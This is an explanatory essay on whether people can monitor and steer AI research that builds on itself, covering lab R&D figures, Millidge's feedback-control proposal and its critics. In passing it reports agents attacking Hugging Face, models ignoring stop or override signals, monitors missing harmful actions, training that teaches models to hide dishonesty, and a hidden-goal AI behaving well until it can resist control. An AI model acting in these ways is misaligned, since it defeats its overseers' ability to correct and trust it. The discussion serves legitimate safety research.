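# Whether Humans Can Monitor and Steer AI Research That Builds on Itself

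## What it means for AI research to build on itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For decades the idea had little to do with daily work in AI. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their own research their models do, and whether people can monitor and steer this process became a practical question.

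AI research that builds on itself can be described as a sequence of generations. A generation is one model, together with the research and training that produced it. Each model takes some part in the research behind the next one, so a mistake made in one generation can carry over into later ones.

### The research cycle and who does what

AI research runs in a cycle. Researchers choose a question, design an experiment to answer it, run the experiment, judge the result, and use what worked to train the next model. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, breaks this cycle into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch rates how much AI contributes to each task, from 0 (nothing) to 5 (the whole task, with little or no human involvement). At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks under close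 direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, have both used this scheme to describe their own work.

Humans still mostly choose the research questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of the company's coding agents (models that write and run code over many steps) by Epoch's categories and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. It adds that people at OpenAI still set the priorities, choose which ideas and findings to follow up, and make the final decision on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation paper, likewise found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda.

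Humans' lead is less secure in the small, everyday choices of research. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described a test of such choices in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various versions of its Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The test is decent evidence that models are getting better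 at these decisions, but not that they match researchers overall.

Experiment design has moved further toward automation. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The problem was also unusually well suited to automated research because the agents could measure their progress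 at each step with a single number.

AI does the most in the parts of research that involve building and running things. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company also tests each new model on making the training code for a small model run faster without failing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. At OpenAI, agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. However, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

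It is harder to say whether people or AI judge the results. People at both companies decide which findings to trust, but AI increasingly supplies the evidence they use. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. Anthropic's figure for Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks, 76% in May 2026, is based on a Claude judge's verdicts, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to measure how often its own agents succeed.

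The last step, training the next model, closes the loop. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey of methods by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), describes a fully automated version in which a model gathers or generates training data, selects the best of it, updates its own parameters and refines its answers, while an automated evaluation layer steers the process. Each round, they write, "depends on and amplifies prior results". Parts of this are already common practice. One of the survey's examples is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text for training language models. Its makers had an existing model, Llama 3, rate pages for educational value, trained a classifier on those ratings, and used the classifier's scores to decide which text to keep. Any model trained on the collection therefore learns from text that an earlier model helped select.

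In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a single figure for the whole cycle. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. The figure deserves some caution because no standard method exists for producing it, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

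### Speed and direction

Most public discussion of this process concerns its speed. In the usual account, which Rodriguez gives in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a company hands coding and experiments to its AI, so the next and more powerful model arrives sooner, does more of the work, and brings the one after it sooner still. Each round leaves less time to verify a model before it starts helping with the next. A thorough safety review that took three months would take up a quarter of the time between models if they arrived a year apart, half if they arrived six months apart, and all of it if they arrived three months apart.

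The direction of a research process consists of the questions it pursues, the measures it optimises and the dispositions of the models it produces. Direction and speed can change independently.

Suppose a model tends to rank research proposals slightly higher than their merits warrant when they have a clear automatic score. Researchers ask it to help choose training tasks and tests for its successor. Half of the candidate tasks can be scored automatically, such as by checking whether a program runs correctly. The other half need an expert's judgement, such as whether an explanation is honest about its own weak points. An unbiased selection of 100 tasks would contain 50 of each kind. The model proposes 55 that can be scored automatically and 45 that need an expert. The researchers see a list of sensible tasks and accept it.

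The successor gets slightly more practice on tasks that are scored automatically. Suppose the old model scored 60 out of 100 on both kinds of test, while the new one scores 70 on the automatically scored kind and 55 on the kind that needs judgement. The new model would average 62.5 on an evenly split set of tests, 63.25 with the 55–45 tilt towards automatic scoring, and 65.5 if the tilt grew to 70–30. All three averages are higher than the old model's 60, even though the new model is worse at tasks that need judgement. Because the same bias has shaped both the training and the tests, the average score is a poor way to detect it.

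The successor may have the same preference, a stronger one or a weaker one, and the researchers may notice the tilt and restore the balance. The example shows that a fault in direction may not look like a fault at the time, and that it can arise without anyone intending it. Such a fault could also be deliberate. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the development of future systems.

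### AI as an input and AI in control

In November 2026, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes that his views are his own, distinguished weak from strong recursion in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Much of the argument about recursive self-improvement conflates the two. Weak recursion means that a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for further railways. Ball regards this as the historical norm, and AI has been an input to AI research for years. Strong recursion means that a technology can autonomously plan and develop its successor. Ball writes that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

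Ball was responding to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Ball suspects that human researchers very often specify those tasks, working from objectives set by managers and executives, so he sees ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion. Anthropic's own measurements, which use Epoch's scale, also suggest this. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale's top level would require a system to identify a problem, work out what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution, all without people. Anthropic has not recorded that level anywhere.

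The distinction matters for policy. Ball supports laws against giving AI control of its successors' development with little or no practical human oversight. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because safety research depends on AI tools. His employer has an obvious stake in that conclusion, though his claim about safety research agrees with what RAND's researchers found.

But the distinction is less useful for settling whether people control the direction of research. In the example of the easily scored tasks, people set the goals, read the proposals and approved the training run, which makes it weak recursion by Ball's definition. They still did not stop the bias. Human control at the top protects the direction of research only to the extent that the people in control can tell when something further down has shifted it.

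Anthropic treats the handover of control as one of three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, which Favaro and Clark think is the more likely course on present evidence, AI does most of the development work while people continue to set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors and people move mostly into oversight and verification. Anthropic says it is "least certain about" how, or whether, the third future would solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend. Models might find solutions that people have missed, or have the wisdom to halt development if they cannot. Or the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Anthropic also allows that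 people may fail to build and verify the tools they would need to tell which of these courses they are on. The company has a close view of the work, but it presents these outcomes only as possibilities and gives no probability or measured rate of growth.

OpenAI also acknowledges that it does not yet know how to safely reach what it calls "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

### Watching and correcting

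Monitoring means collecting evidence about the models and the research process while the research runs. Steering means using that evidence to change the process, by retraining models, redirecting, slowing or stopping the research, or returning to an earlier model. OpenAI did both in the summer of 2026. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During the pause it made its research environments more secure and extended its monitoring. In August it placed further restrictions on Astra, its most advanced model. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by another 59.2%, but researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Correcting one part of a research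 programme can therefore leave the total amount of work nearly unchanged.

Developers can also slow down as a precaution rather than in response to a measurement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced at the end of November that each new model would get six extra weeks of calibration before large-scale training, as Dima (2026) reported in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*. He said that no actual or suspected incident at the company had prompted the decision. The arrangement runs until January, when Anthropic will review the results and may extend it.

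Monitoring nearly always relies on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for properties that nobody can measure directly, as a test score may stand in for alignment. In a mild example from Anthropic, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Epoch AI calls the habit of tracking whatever is easiest to measure "streetlighting", after the story of the man who searches for his keys under the lamp.

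"Interpretability" has two senses here. Model interpretability is the study of a network's internal workings, and it is one of several sources of monitoring results. A monitoring result, whatever its source, is interpretable if it supports a justified conclusion about the thing one cares about. For example, Anthropic passes the actions of its research and engineering agents through an automated monitor, which blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August 2026, according to Raj. One would expect that rate if the agents rarely attempted anything harmful, or if they attempted it more often and the monitor missed most of the cases. Without knowing how much the monitor misses, one cannot tell which explanation is right.

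Some researchers propose to manage recursive self-improvement by continual correction: accept that each generation will contain mistakes, keep measuring where the process is heading, and adjust it as it runs. Others answer that present understanding and tools are too weak to say what the measurements mean, or to repair a growing error in time. Four questions divide them:

- Do errors in direction grow from one generation to the next, or do they shrink? Small errors that fade need far less correction than small errors that multiply.
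- What does a monitoring result need behind it before it supports a conclusion about the next model?
- Can people follow the research closely enough to judge it, as AI systems do more of the work and supply more of the evidence?
- Once someone detects an error, can they correct it before the affected model has helped to train its successor?

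## The case for steering by continual correction

Beren Millidge (2025) makes the most direct case for continual correction in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem*, posted on his blog on 5 February. Millidge is co-founder and chief scientist of the AI company Zyphra, and earlier co-founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He argues that developers can align a self-improving system only by repeatedly measuring how far it has strayed from its target and pushing it back, not by getting its values right once at the start. Engineers call this method feedback control.

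### Why a good aim is not enough

Developers align today's models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. Millidge thinks methods like this work moderately well on models that learn from a fixed body of text and then stop learning. He doubts they will be enough for systems that keep learning, especially those that recursively improve themselves. Each round of change may shift a system's values, and the next round starts from the shifted values.

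Many early AI alignment theorists concluded from this that people would have to load exactly the right values into the first powerful system, and that those values would have to survive every later round intact. They reasoned that acceptable outcomes are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so a slight error at the start would grow until the outcome was unacceptable. Millidge agrees that the problem is hopeless as stated, but he thinks the theorists assumed, often without noticing, that nobody could correct the system along the way.

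He compares them to engineers who try to reach Mars by launching a rocket in exactly the right direction and never correcting its course. Turbulence and small fluctuations in thrust tilt the rocket slightly as it leaves the atmosphere, and it misses Mars by millions of kilometres. The engineers conclude that nobody can fly to Mars, which is true of unsteered rockets. Real spacecraft carry sensors and thrusters, so they can correct errors that nobody predicted. The comparison explains what feedback does, but it cannot show that AI research behaves like a rocket. Critics reply that spacecraft engineers can rely on known physics, while nobody has a comparable theory of self-improvement.

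*The Specification Trap* (2025), a philosophical paper, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It starts from three known difficulties with writing down values for a machine: facts about what people want do not settle what they ought to want, people hold values that conflict, and rules written for familiar situations can misfire in new ones. Each difficulty has a partial workaround, but once the specification is closed to revision, the workaround for one difficulty brings back another. The paper therefore objects to freezing a statement of values, but leaves room for writing one and revising it.

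### A worked example

A small calculation shows how correction can beat growth. The numbers are an illustration, and nobody has measured them for AI research.

Suppose a model deviates from its intended dispositions by 1 unit, and each generation multiplies the deviation by a growth factor g = 1.3. The deviation is 1.3 units after one generation, 1.69 after two and about 13.8 after ten.

Now suppose that developers measure the deviation before each step and remove a share of it, k = 0.4. They cut the deviation from 1 to 0.6, and growth then brings it up to 0.78. Another round takes it to about 0.61. In general:

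deviation after n generations = starting deviation × [g(1 − k)]ⁿ

After ten generations the deviation is about 0.08. It still tends to grow by 30% per generation, but each correction removes more than the next step adds.

The deviation shrinks when g(1 − k) is less than 1, or equivalently when k is greater than 1 − 1/g. For g = 1.3, k must exceed about 0.23.

| Share removed each time (k) | Net change per generation | Deviation after ten generations |
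|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1.30 | 13.8 |
| 0.20 | × 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | × 0.975 | 0.78 |
| 0.40 | × 0.78 | 0.08 |

Developers who remove only a quarter of the deviation with each correction still make progress, though slowly. This assumes that their measurements are accurate and that they act on them immediately.

The calculation so far includes only an initial error, but real research would presumably add new ones. If every generation adds a new deviation of 0.1, the uncorrected total reaches about 18 after ten generations. With k = 0.4, the deviation settles near 0.45. Continual correction therefore limits the deviation without eliminating it, which is roughly what Millidge hopes for when he speaks of keeping a model's values inside a stable, aligned region.

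### What developers would no longer need

Feedback makes the starting point matter less. Raising the initial deviation in the example from 1 to 2 increases the deviation after ten generations from 13.8 to 27.6 without correction, but only from 0.08 to 0.17 with it. Millidge suggests that some existing models, such as Claude, may already be aligned well enough to serve as a starting point.

Some starting errors are still too large to correct, like launching a rocket pointed at the ground. Suppose we change the example so that the growth factor is 1.3 for a model exactly on target and rises by 0.1 for every unit of deviation. A model that starts 3 units off has a growth factor of 1.6, and removing 40% of the deviation each round still brings it back toward the target, starting with a drop to 2.88 units after the first round. A model that starts 4 units off has a growth factor of 1.7, so it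 ends the first round 4.08 units off and drifts further away after that. Developers can start off target, but only within the range where their corrections work.

Developers could also manage with a rough model of the process, because they need to know only that growth stays under a certain limit, not its exact value. With k = 0.4, the deviation shrinks for any growth factor g below about 1.67. If developers believe that g is 1.3 and it is really 1.5, the deviation still falls to about 0.35 after ten generations.

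Millidge adds a reason from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback. Even a complicated system usually behaves in a simple, nearly linear way close to its target. A simple description is therefore enough to control the system there, and good control keeps the system where that description is accurate. He says the system stays in a sensible place "almost by induction". The argument is sound for many physical systems, but Millidge has no data on whether a model's values change this smoothly under retraining.

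The tolerance for rough models matters because nobody has a precise one. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of how AI models generalise from their training to new situations. He thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. For now, he considers the ability to test alignment methods arguably more important than the methods themselves. Continual correction depends on repeatable tests rather than on the missing theory, which developers would need to predict every later change if they aimed only once.

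Finally, Millidge claims that a controller is often much simpler than the system it controls. A thermostat keeps a house warm without simulating the air in it. Simple controllers can also balance a pole on a moving cart, and hunger and thirst steer the behaviour of complex animals fairly well. Much of industry relies on PID controllers, which base each correction on the current deviation, the sum of past deviations and how fast the deviation is changing. The controller in the worked example uses only the current deviation, so the deviation never falls below 0.45 when new errors keep arriving. A controller that also uses the sum of past deviations can remove this kind of steady offset.

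If the claim holds for AI, people could use weaker systems, which they understand better, to steer stronger ones. Any overseer of a superhuman system will be simpler than the system, so oversight depends on whether this is possible. The thermostat is weak evidence that it is, because a capable model might try to mislead its overseer, which a house cannot do. Millidge himself lists the model's cooperation as one of his conditions.

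### What the proposal requires

A developer trying this would need sensors that detect misalignment, actuators that correct it and a defined target to steer towards. The delay between an error and its correction would have to be short, and the starting model would have to accept correction. Millidge presents most of these requirements as open problems. *Out of Control* (2025) separately calls for formal control theory in alignment, and identifies the lack of formalisation as one of two systematic gaps in existing work on alignment and control.

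Tests have to cover the different ways a model can go wrong. Suppose a model deviates by 1 in honesty and by 1 in willingness to accept shutdown, both deviations grow by 30% per generation unless corrected, and developers test only honesty. After ten generations they have reduced the first deviation to 0.08, while the second has reached 13.8. Millidge therefore wants many kinds of test, including behavioural evaluations, simulated situations, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour and interpretability. Unlike most engineers, AI developers can inspect every parameter and internal signal of their system, but Millidge concedes that making sense of them will probably take significant advances in interpretability.

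The tests also have to run again in each generation. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a change to the way a system improves itself may invalidate earlier verification results. For example, a test that worked on a model trained by people may not work on a model whose training procedure an AI has rewritten. According to the survey, trustworthiness requires evidence and effective safeguards across successive updates, including changes that later versions inherit.

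*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tests a measure of drift with an automatic stopping rule. The researchers had one small language model revise its own answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds. A "goal drift index" tracked changes in the answers' meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern, and the process stopped if the index passed a threshold calibrated beforehand. The index averaged 0.335, below the threshold of 0.44, while scores rose by 18.3% on coding and 16.8% on mathematics. Truthfulness improved by only 3.8%, and all the recorded rule violations occurred on those tasks, more than half of them fabrications. The trial is poor evidence about successive generations of AI research because the researchers only prompted one model repeatedly and trained no successor. They also give inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that reached a stable result, 27.5% in one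 place and 91.5% in another. The trial does show that a developer can turn "stop if the model drifts" into a concrete rule.

Actuators are the means of changing a model, such as training it further, adjusting its internal signals while it runs, or editing its parameters to remove a concept. According to Millidge, developers need to know each method's sign, meaning whether using it makes a given deviation smaller or larger, but they don't need to understand exactly how it works. In his example, a driver with a dial marked "go left" can cope if it turns the car more or less sharply than expected, but not if it turns the car right. In the worked example, a correction with the wrong sign adds 40% to the deviation each time instead of removing 40%. After ten generations the deviation is about 399, far worse than if the developers had done nothing. Training that was meant to make a model honest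 could have the wrong sign if it taught the model to hide its dishonesty.

Developers also need a target and a way to calculate how far a model is from it. Millidge says they must define both mathematically, but he does not supply the definitions. Other researchers disagree about whether the target should stay fixed. *ReSI* (2026), which applies recursive improvement to safety, holds its standard constant and validates each update with a fixed "Pareto gate". The term usually means a test that an update passes if it improves on one measure without getting worse on another. Because the gate is fixed, a system cannot lower the standard to approve an update that makes it worse. *The Specification Trap* warns that a target closed to revision will fail as systems become more capable and autonomous. People could address both concerns by revising the target between generations, using what they learned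 from the last one, while giving the model under test no power to change it.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) proposes a more modest aim called correctability, which means that people can detect and repair a system's misalignments over time, even if they never eliminate them. Such a system must be transparent to human monitors and respond to adjustment, and any drift must produce detectable signals. On this view, silent drift is worse than misalignment present from the start, because people may not notice it until too late. In the worked example, a model that begins with a visible deviation of 2 is back to 0.17 after ten generations, whereas one that begins with an invisible deviation of 0.1 has reached about 1.4 and is still getting worse.

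The remaining requirement is a starting model that accepts correction, a disposition researchers call corrigibility. Millidge reasons that a well-aligned AI will try to stay aligned, so it should help its controllers, or at least not work against them. If so, each generation only has to cooperate enough for people to correct it before it helps build the next.

Good values may not be enough to produce that cooperation. *Position* (2026) defines controllability as whether a running AI system yields when someone with authority stops, overrides or redirects it, and treats this as separate from having good values. On ControlBench, a test the paper introduces, current aligned systems sometimes failed to obey stop or override signals. The result weakens Millidge's hope that aligned systems will also be corrigible. It also suggests a remedy that fits his approach, which is for developers to measure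 controllability directly and train for it.

### Keeping people in the loop

Long delays can make a controllable system uncontrollable, but Millidge thinks AI developers have an advantage over rocket engineers. Developers can pause a self-improving system after each round, for as long as they need, to test and correct the model, whereas engineers can't halt a rocket in flight to study its course. Even without a pause, he expects each round to take weeks or months if it involves extensive retraining, which would leave time for people to take part directly and evaluate the system thoroughly at every step. The advantage would shrink if a system could improve itself through much faster changes to its algorithms. In that case, he writes, developers would have to slow the process or speed up their tests.

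OpenAI has already gone through such a cycle with one model. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing evaluations had missed, so the company paused access. It used the failures to build new evaluations, improved the model's alignment, began to monitor whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. The episode is evidence that a developer can measure, pause, correct and resume, although people discovered the problem only by using the model.

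OpenAI also began to test before taking larger steps. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, according to its August 2026 post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Correction can also be quick when the problem is a visible act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and that its teams should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. These delays and costs are manageable, but an alarm for forbidden actions might not detect a slow change in what a model values.

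Pausing gives people time to intervene, but they can use that time only if they understand the work well enough. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, propose keeping people involved in the research itself. They contrast this with the goal of self-improvement, which is to remove people from the research as soon as possible. Under "co-improvement", developers build AI specifically to do research with people, and each side improves the other's abilities and understanding.

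People and AI would work together to choose problems, create tests, propose methods, design and run experiments, and analyse errors. They would also develop safety methods and the values for future models. Weston and Foerster note that developers made models much better at coding by concentrating on it, while skill at research collaboration has mostly been a by-product of general progress. They want new benchmarks that measure this skill and training data that improves it.

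Their safety argument resembles Millidge's. People who take part in every step can see the work more clearly and have more chances to guide it. A fully autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI" in a way that ignores human needs. Co-improvement would also add a sensor to Millidge's list, because researchers who helped design an experiment may notice that its question is subtly wrong, which a fixed set of tests could miss.

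Weston and Foerster also claim that co-improvement would be faster, because people and AI are good at different things and past breakthroughs took human researchers many intermediate results and dead ends. If they are right, developers would not have to choose between speed and control. They report no experiment comparing the two approaches, but humans intervened often in OpenAI's longer agent tasks, which suggests that human steering still contributed in mid-2026. The claim may not hold for long, because it rests partly on AI being too immature to improve itself fully, and they expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. The safety argument might eventually have to stand without the argument from speed.

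Jack Clark (2025) wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 437* that co-improvement is a sensible goal but may be hard to achieve. He wondered whether its supporters were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist" as automated AI research approached. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies whose choices will help determine whether co-improvement is achieved.

Others would allow the research to continue only if humans stay involved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) endorses a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which called for explicit human approval and help whenever an AI system copies or improves itself. The paper proposes requiring human oversight until developers have a strong safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe without that oversight. Until then, AI reviewers could help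 people understand the work but could not replace them.

It is less clear how much of the steering people would do themselves. One supporter, replying to *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* on the forum LessWrong, estimated that more than 80% of feedback control consists of human oversight and automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the safety research. On that view, Millidge's proposal mainly gives existing work a common purpose and clearer requirements.

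Pachocki thinks that steering and slowing down should go together. Millidge considered a halt to AI progress very unlikely because of the money invested and the speed at which the technology spreads, which was one of his reasons for preparing to steer. Pachocki agrees that safety research has to advance alongside the models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback grew out of general AI research, and reasoning models made it possible to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. He wants increasingly automated research to concentrate on producing more such tools, while developers build the safety case for each more capable model step by step. But he would let confidence in safety limit the pace, and he expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck. In September 2026 he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring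 well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

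## The case that people cannot see or correct well enough

Most critics of continual correction agree that developers would have to steer a self-improving system, but doubt that anybody knows enough to do it. Some point out that developers have no theory of where the process is going and no defined target for it. Others fear that the most dangerous fault would stay hidden until the system was strong enough to resist correction.

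### Steering without a theory

One reader replied to Millidge's post that nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement. Without that knowledge, developers cannot plot the path a series of models would take towards good values, so they cannot tell whether a given change leads away from that path. The reader thought most of Millidge's advice amounted to learning the physics of alignment, which is the hard part, and that control theory offered a framework at best.

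Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, used rockets to argue the other side in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is set in a world where people build aircraft and simple rockets but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso expects to reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and letting the pilot adjust. Beth, who speaks for MIRI, replies that nobody can yet plot any realistic path to the Moon, and that the right path may not involve pointing at the Moon at all. Her colleagues are trying to work out how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles an airless Earth for ever. They do not expect anyone to travel by cannon, but they reason that people who cannot solve this simple problem are not ready to plan a Moon landing.

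Beth agrees that nobody can predict the winds and that the pilot will have to steer. But she first wants a calculation that would take a rocket to the Moon in a perfect vacuum, because engineers might then add steering jets to cope with real conditions. Without that calculation, she puts the chance of success at roughly zero. Millidge's picture of theorists who forgot about steering does not fit this dialogue. He and Yudkowsky both want to steer, but they disagree about how much people must understand before they try.

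In orbital flight, even a pilot with good instruments can need theory to steer correctly. Suppose an astronaut wants to catch up with a craft ahead of her in the same orbit, and fires her engine to push herself straight towards it. The extra speed carries her into a higher orbit that takes longer to complete, so she falls further behind even though she can see her target perfectly. Millidge's method depends on developers knowing which way to make each correction, and his critics doubt that common sense is enough to work that out.

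Building powerful systems does not show that this understanding exists. The Future of Life Institute published a version of the rocket comparison in which a civilisation without calculus reaches space after many years of trial and error but still cannot steer to a chosen place. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view of AI companies in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the chapter on the companies' alignment methods is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science".

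Millidge's best reply is that developers can find out whether a correction helps or hurts by trying it. They can apply a training method to a small or paused model, test the model again, and drop the method if it made things worse. The astronaut would also learn from one failed attempt, provided she had fuel left. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that Newtonian mechanics was useful but not sufficient for reaching the Moon, since engineers had many other problems to solve.

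Researchers can also build theory for one part of the problem at a time. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) note that existing methods of adjusting a model's internal signals rest mainly on empirical insight and have no theoretical performance guarantees. They apply control theory to fill that gap. But their work concerns the behaviour of a finished model, while Millidge's critics are asking what happens when one model helps to train the next.

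Experiments are least helpful where the process changes abruptly. Another of Millidge's readers pointed out that control theory often assumes that quantities vary smoothly, whereas self-improvement proceeds in finite steps, and a small change might have large effects. A new capability could also break the trend developers had been extrapolating.

In the previous section's worked example, the growth factor is 1.3 and each correction removes 40% of the deviation, so a deviation of 1 falls to 0.29 after five generations. Suppose such a break comes in the sixth generation, which gains an ability that raises the growth factor to 2. The same correction now lets the deviation grow by 20% per generation, and it passes 0.7 after five more. To shrink it, developers would have to remove more than half of the deviation each time. They could not have foreseen this from the first five generations, but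 they could notice the reversal and respond if their tests still worked. The lack of a theory is therefore a strong objection to predicting the next model from the last few, but a weaker one to taking small steps and testing after each.

### No target and no gauge

According to another reply to Millidge, AI developers have only a vague idea of what the target for a model should be, and no reliable way to tell how close the model is to it. A heating engineer, by contrast, knows what temperature the house should be and can measure it with a thermometer.

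The reply is right that "controllers are only as good as the feedback you send them", but it goes too far in claiming that developers with a reliable measure would not need control theory because they could train the model until it reached the target. Training a model to its target is itself feedback control, with a correction strength of 1, and developers would have to repeat it whenever the system changed itself again.

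Suppose that the tests in the worked example always read 0.5 too low, so that a real deviation of 1 appears as 0.5. Developers who remove 40% of the deviation they measure would then correct too little. The real deviation would rise from 1 and settle near 1.18, while the tests would show about 0.68. A controller that also responds to the sum of past readings would bring the test reading down to zero, and the developers would believe that they had finished. But the real deviation would settle at 0.5, because improving the controller does not remove the error in the measurement.

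The error may also grow as developers rely on the test. A measure tends to become less accurate once people optimise for it, an observation known as Goodhart's law. A model trained repeatedly to pass an honesty test may learn what the test rewards instead of becoming more honest.

The target is hard to define. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* concedes that the usual standard is "quite hazy" and proposes a clearer one, which requires in part that people become able to obtain a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from superintelligent AI agents. This definition would help people recognise success, but developers could not use it to measure how far today's model is from success, which they need to know to control it.

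One commenter on Boaz Barak's *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* (2025) proposed a more practical standard, that models reach nearly zero failures on tasks within their abilities before anyone builds more powerful ones. They should almost never delete a whole codebase, lie in their chain of thought or refuse a request improperly. Developers can count such failures, but another commenter warned against aiming for zero, because a falling count looks like progress even if the cause remains.

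For some behaviours, developers can define a target and measure how far a model is from it. They can record how often a model ignores an order to stop, for example, as ControlBench does. Nobody has an equivalent measure for everything people mean by good values. This objection holds against Millidge's proposal as he states it, but it does not rule out a narrower form of steering, in which developers control the behaviours they can measure and remain uncertain about the rest.

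### A fault that is present from the start

The discussion so far has assumed that a deviation starts small and grows. One reader told Millidge that this misrepresents the pessimists, who think the first capable AI already has the wrong goals. In their view, it accepts correction because it is too weak to gain anything by resisting. Later models still have the wrong goals, and at some level of intelligence they recognise that removing human control would serve those goals better. This argument does not need any mechanism that amplifies errors. The reader did not share the pessimists' view, and put the chance that future AI will keep caring about what it says it cares about at roughly 67%.

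On this account, the goals would not drift, and the behaviour would stay good until resistance became worthwhile. The tests could therefore read zero in every generation, leaving continual correction with nothing to act on.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the two situations Before and After. Before, an AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After, it could do both, so it must never try. Developers have to align the system Before, and the alignment must still hold After, in conditions they could never safely test. The book's online supplement compares this to testing how a colleague, Bob, would behave as a dictator by making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well while the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, but that reveals little about what he would do with an army.

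The supplement considers two ways around the difficulty. Researchers could read the AI's internal workings and predict how it would think if it had a real chance to take over, or they could deceive it into believing that it had one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods depend on a theory of AI cognition that nobody has tested on an AI with a real chance to take over, so the argument from hidden faults relies here on the argument from missing theory. A system that builds smarter successors makes the problem worse, because the successors' internals are likely to differ from those the researchers studied.

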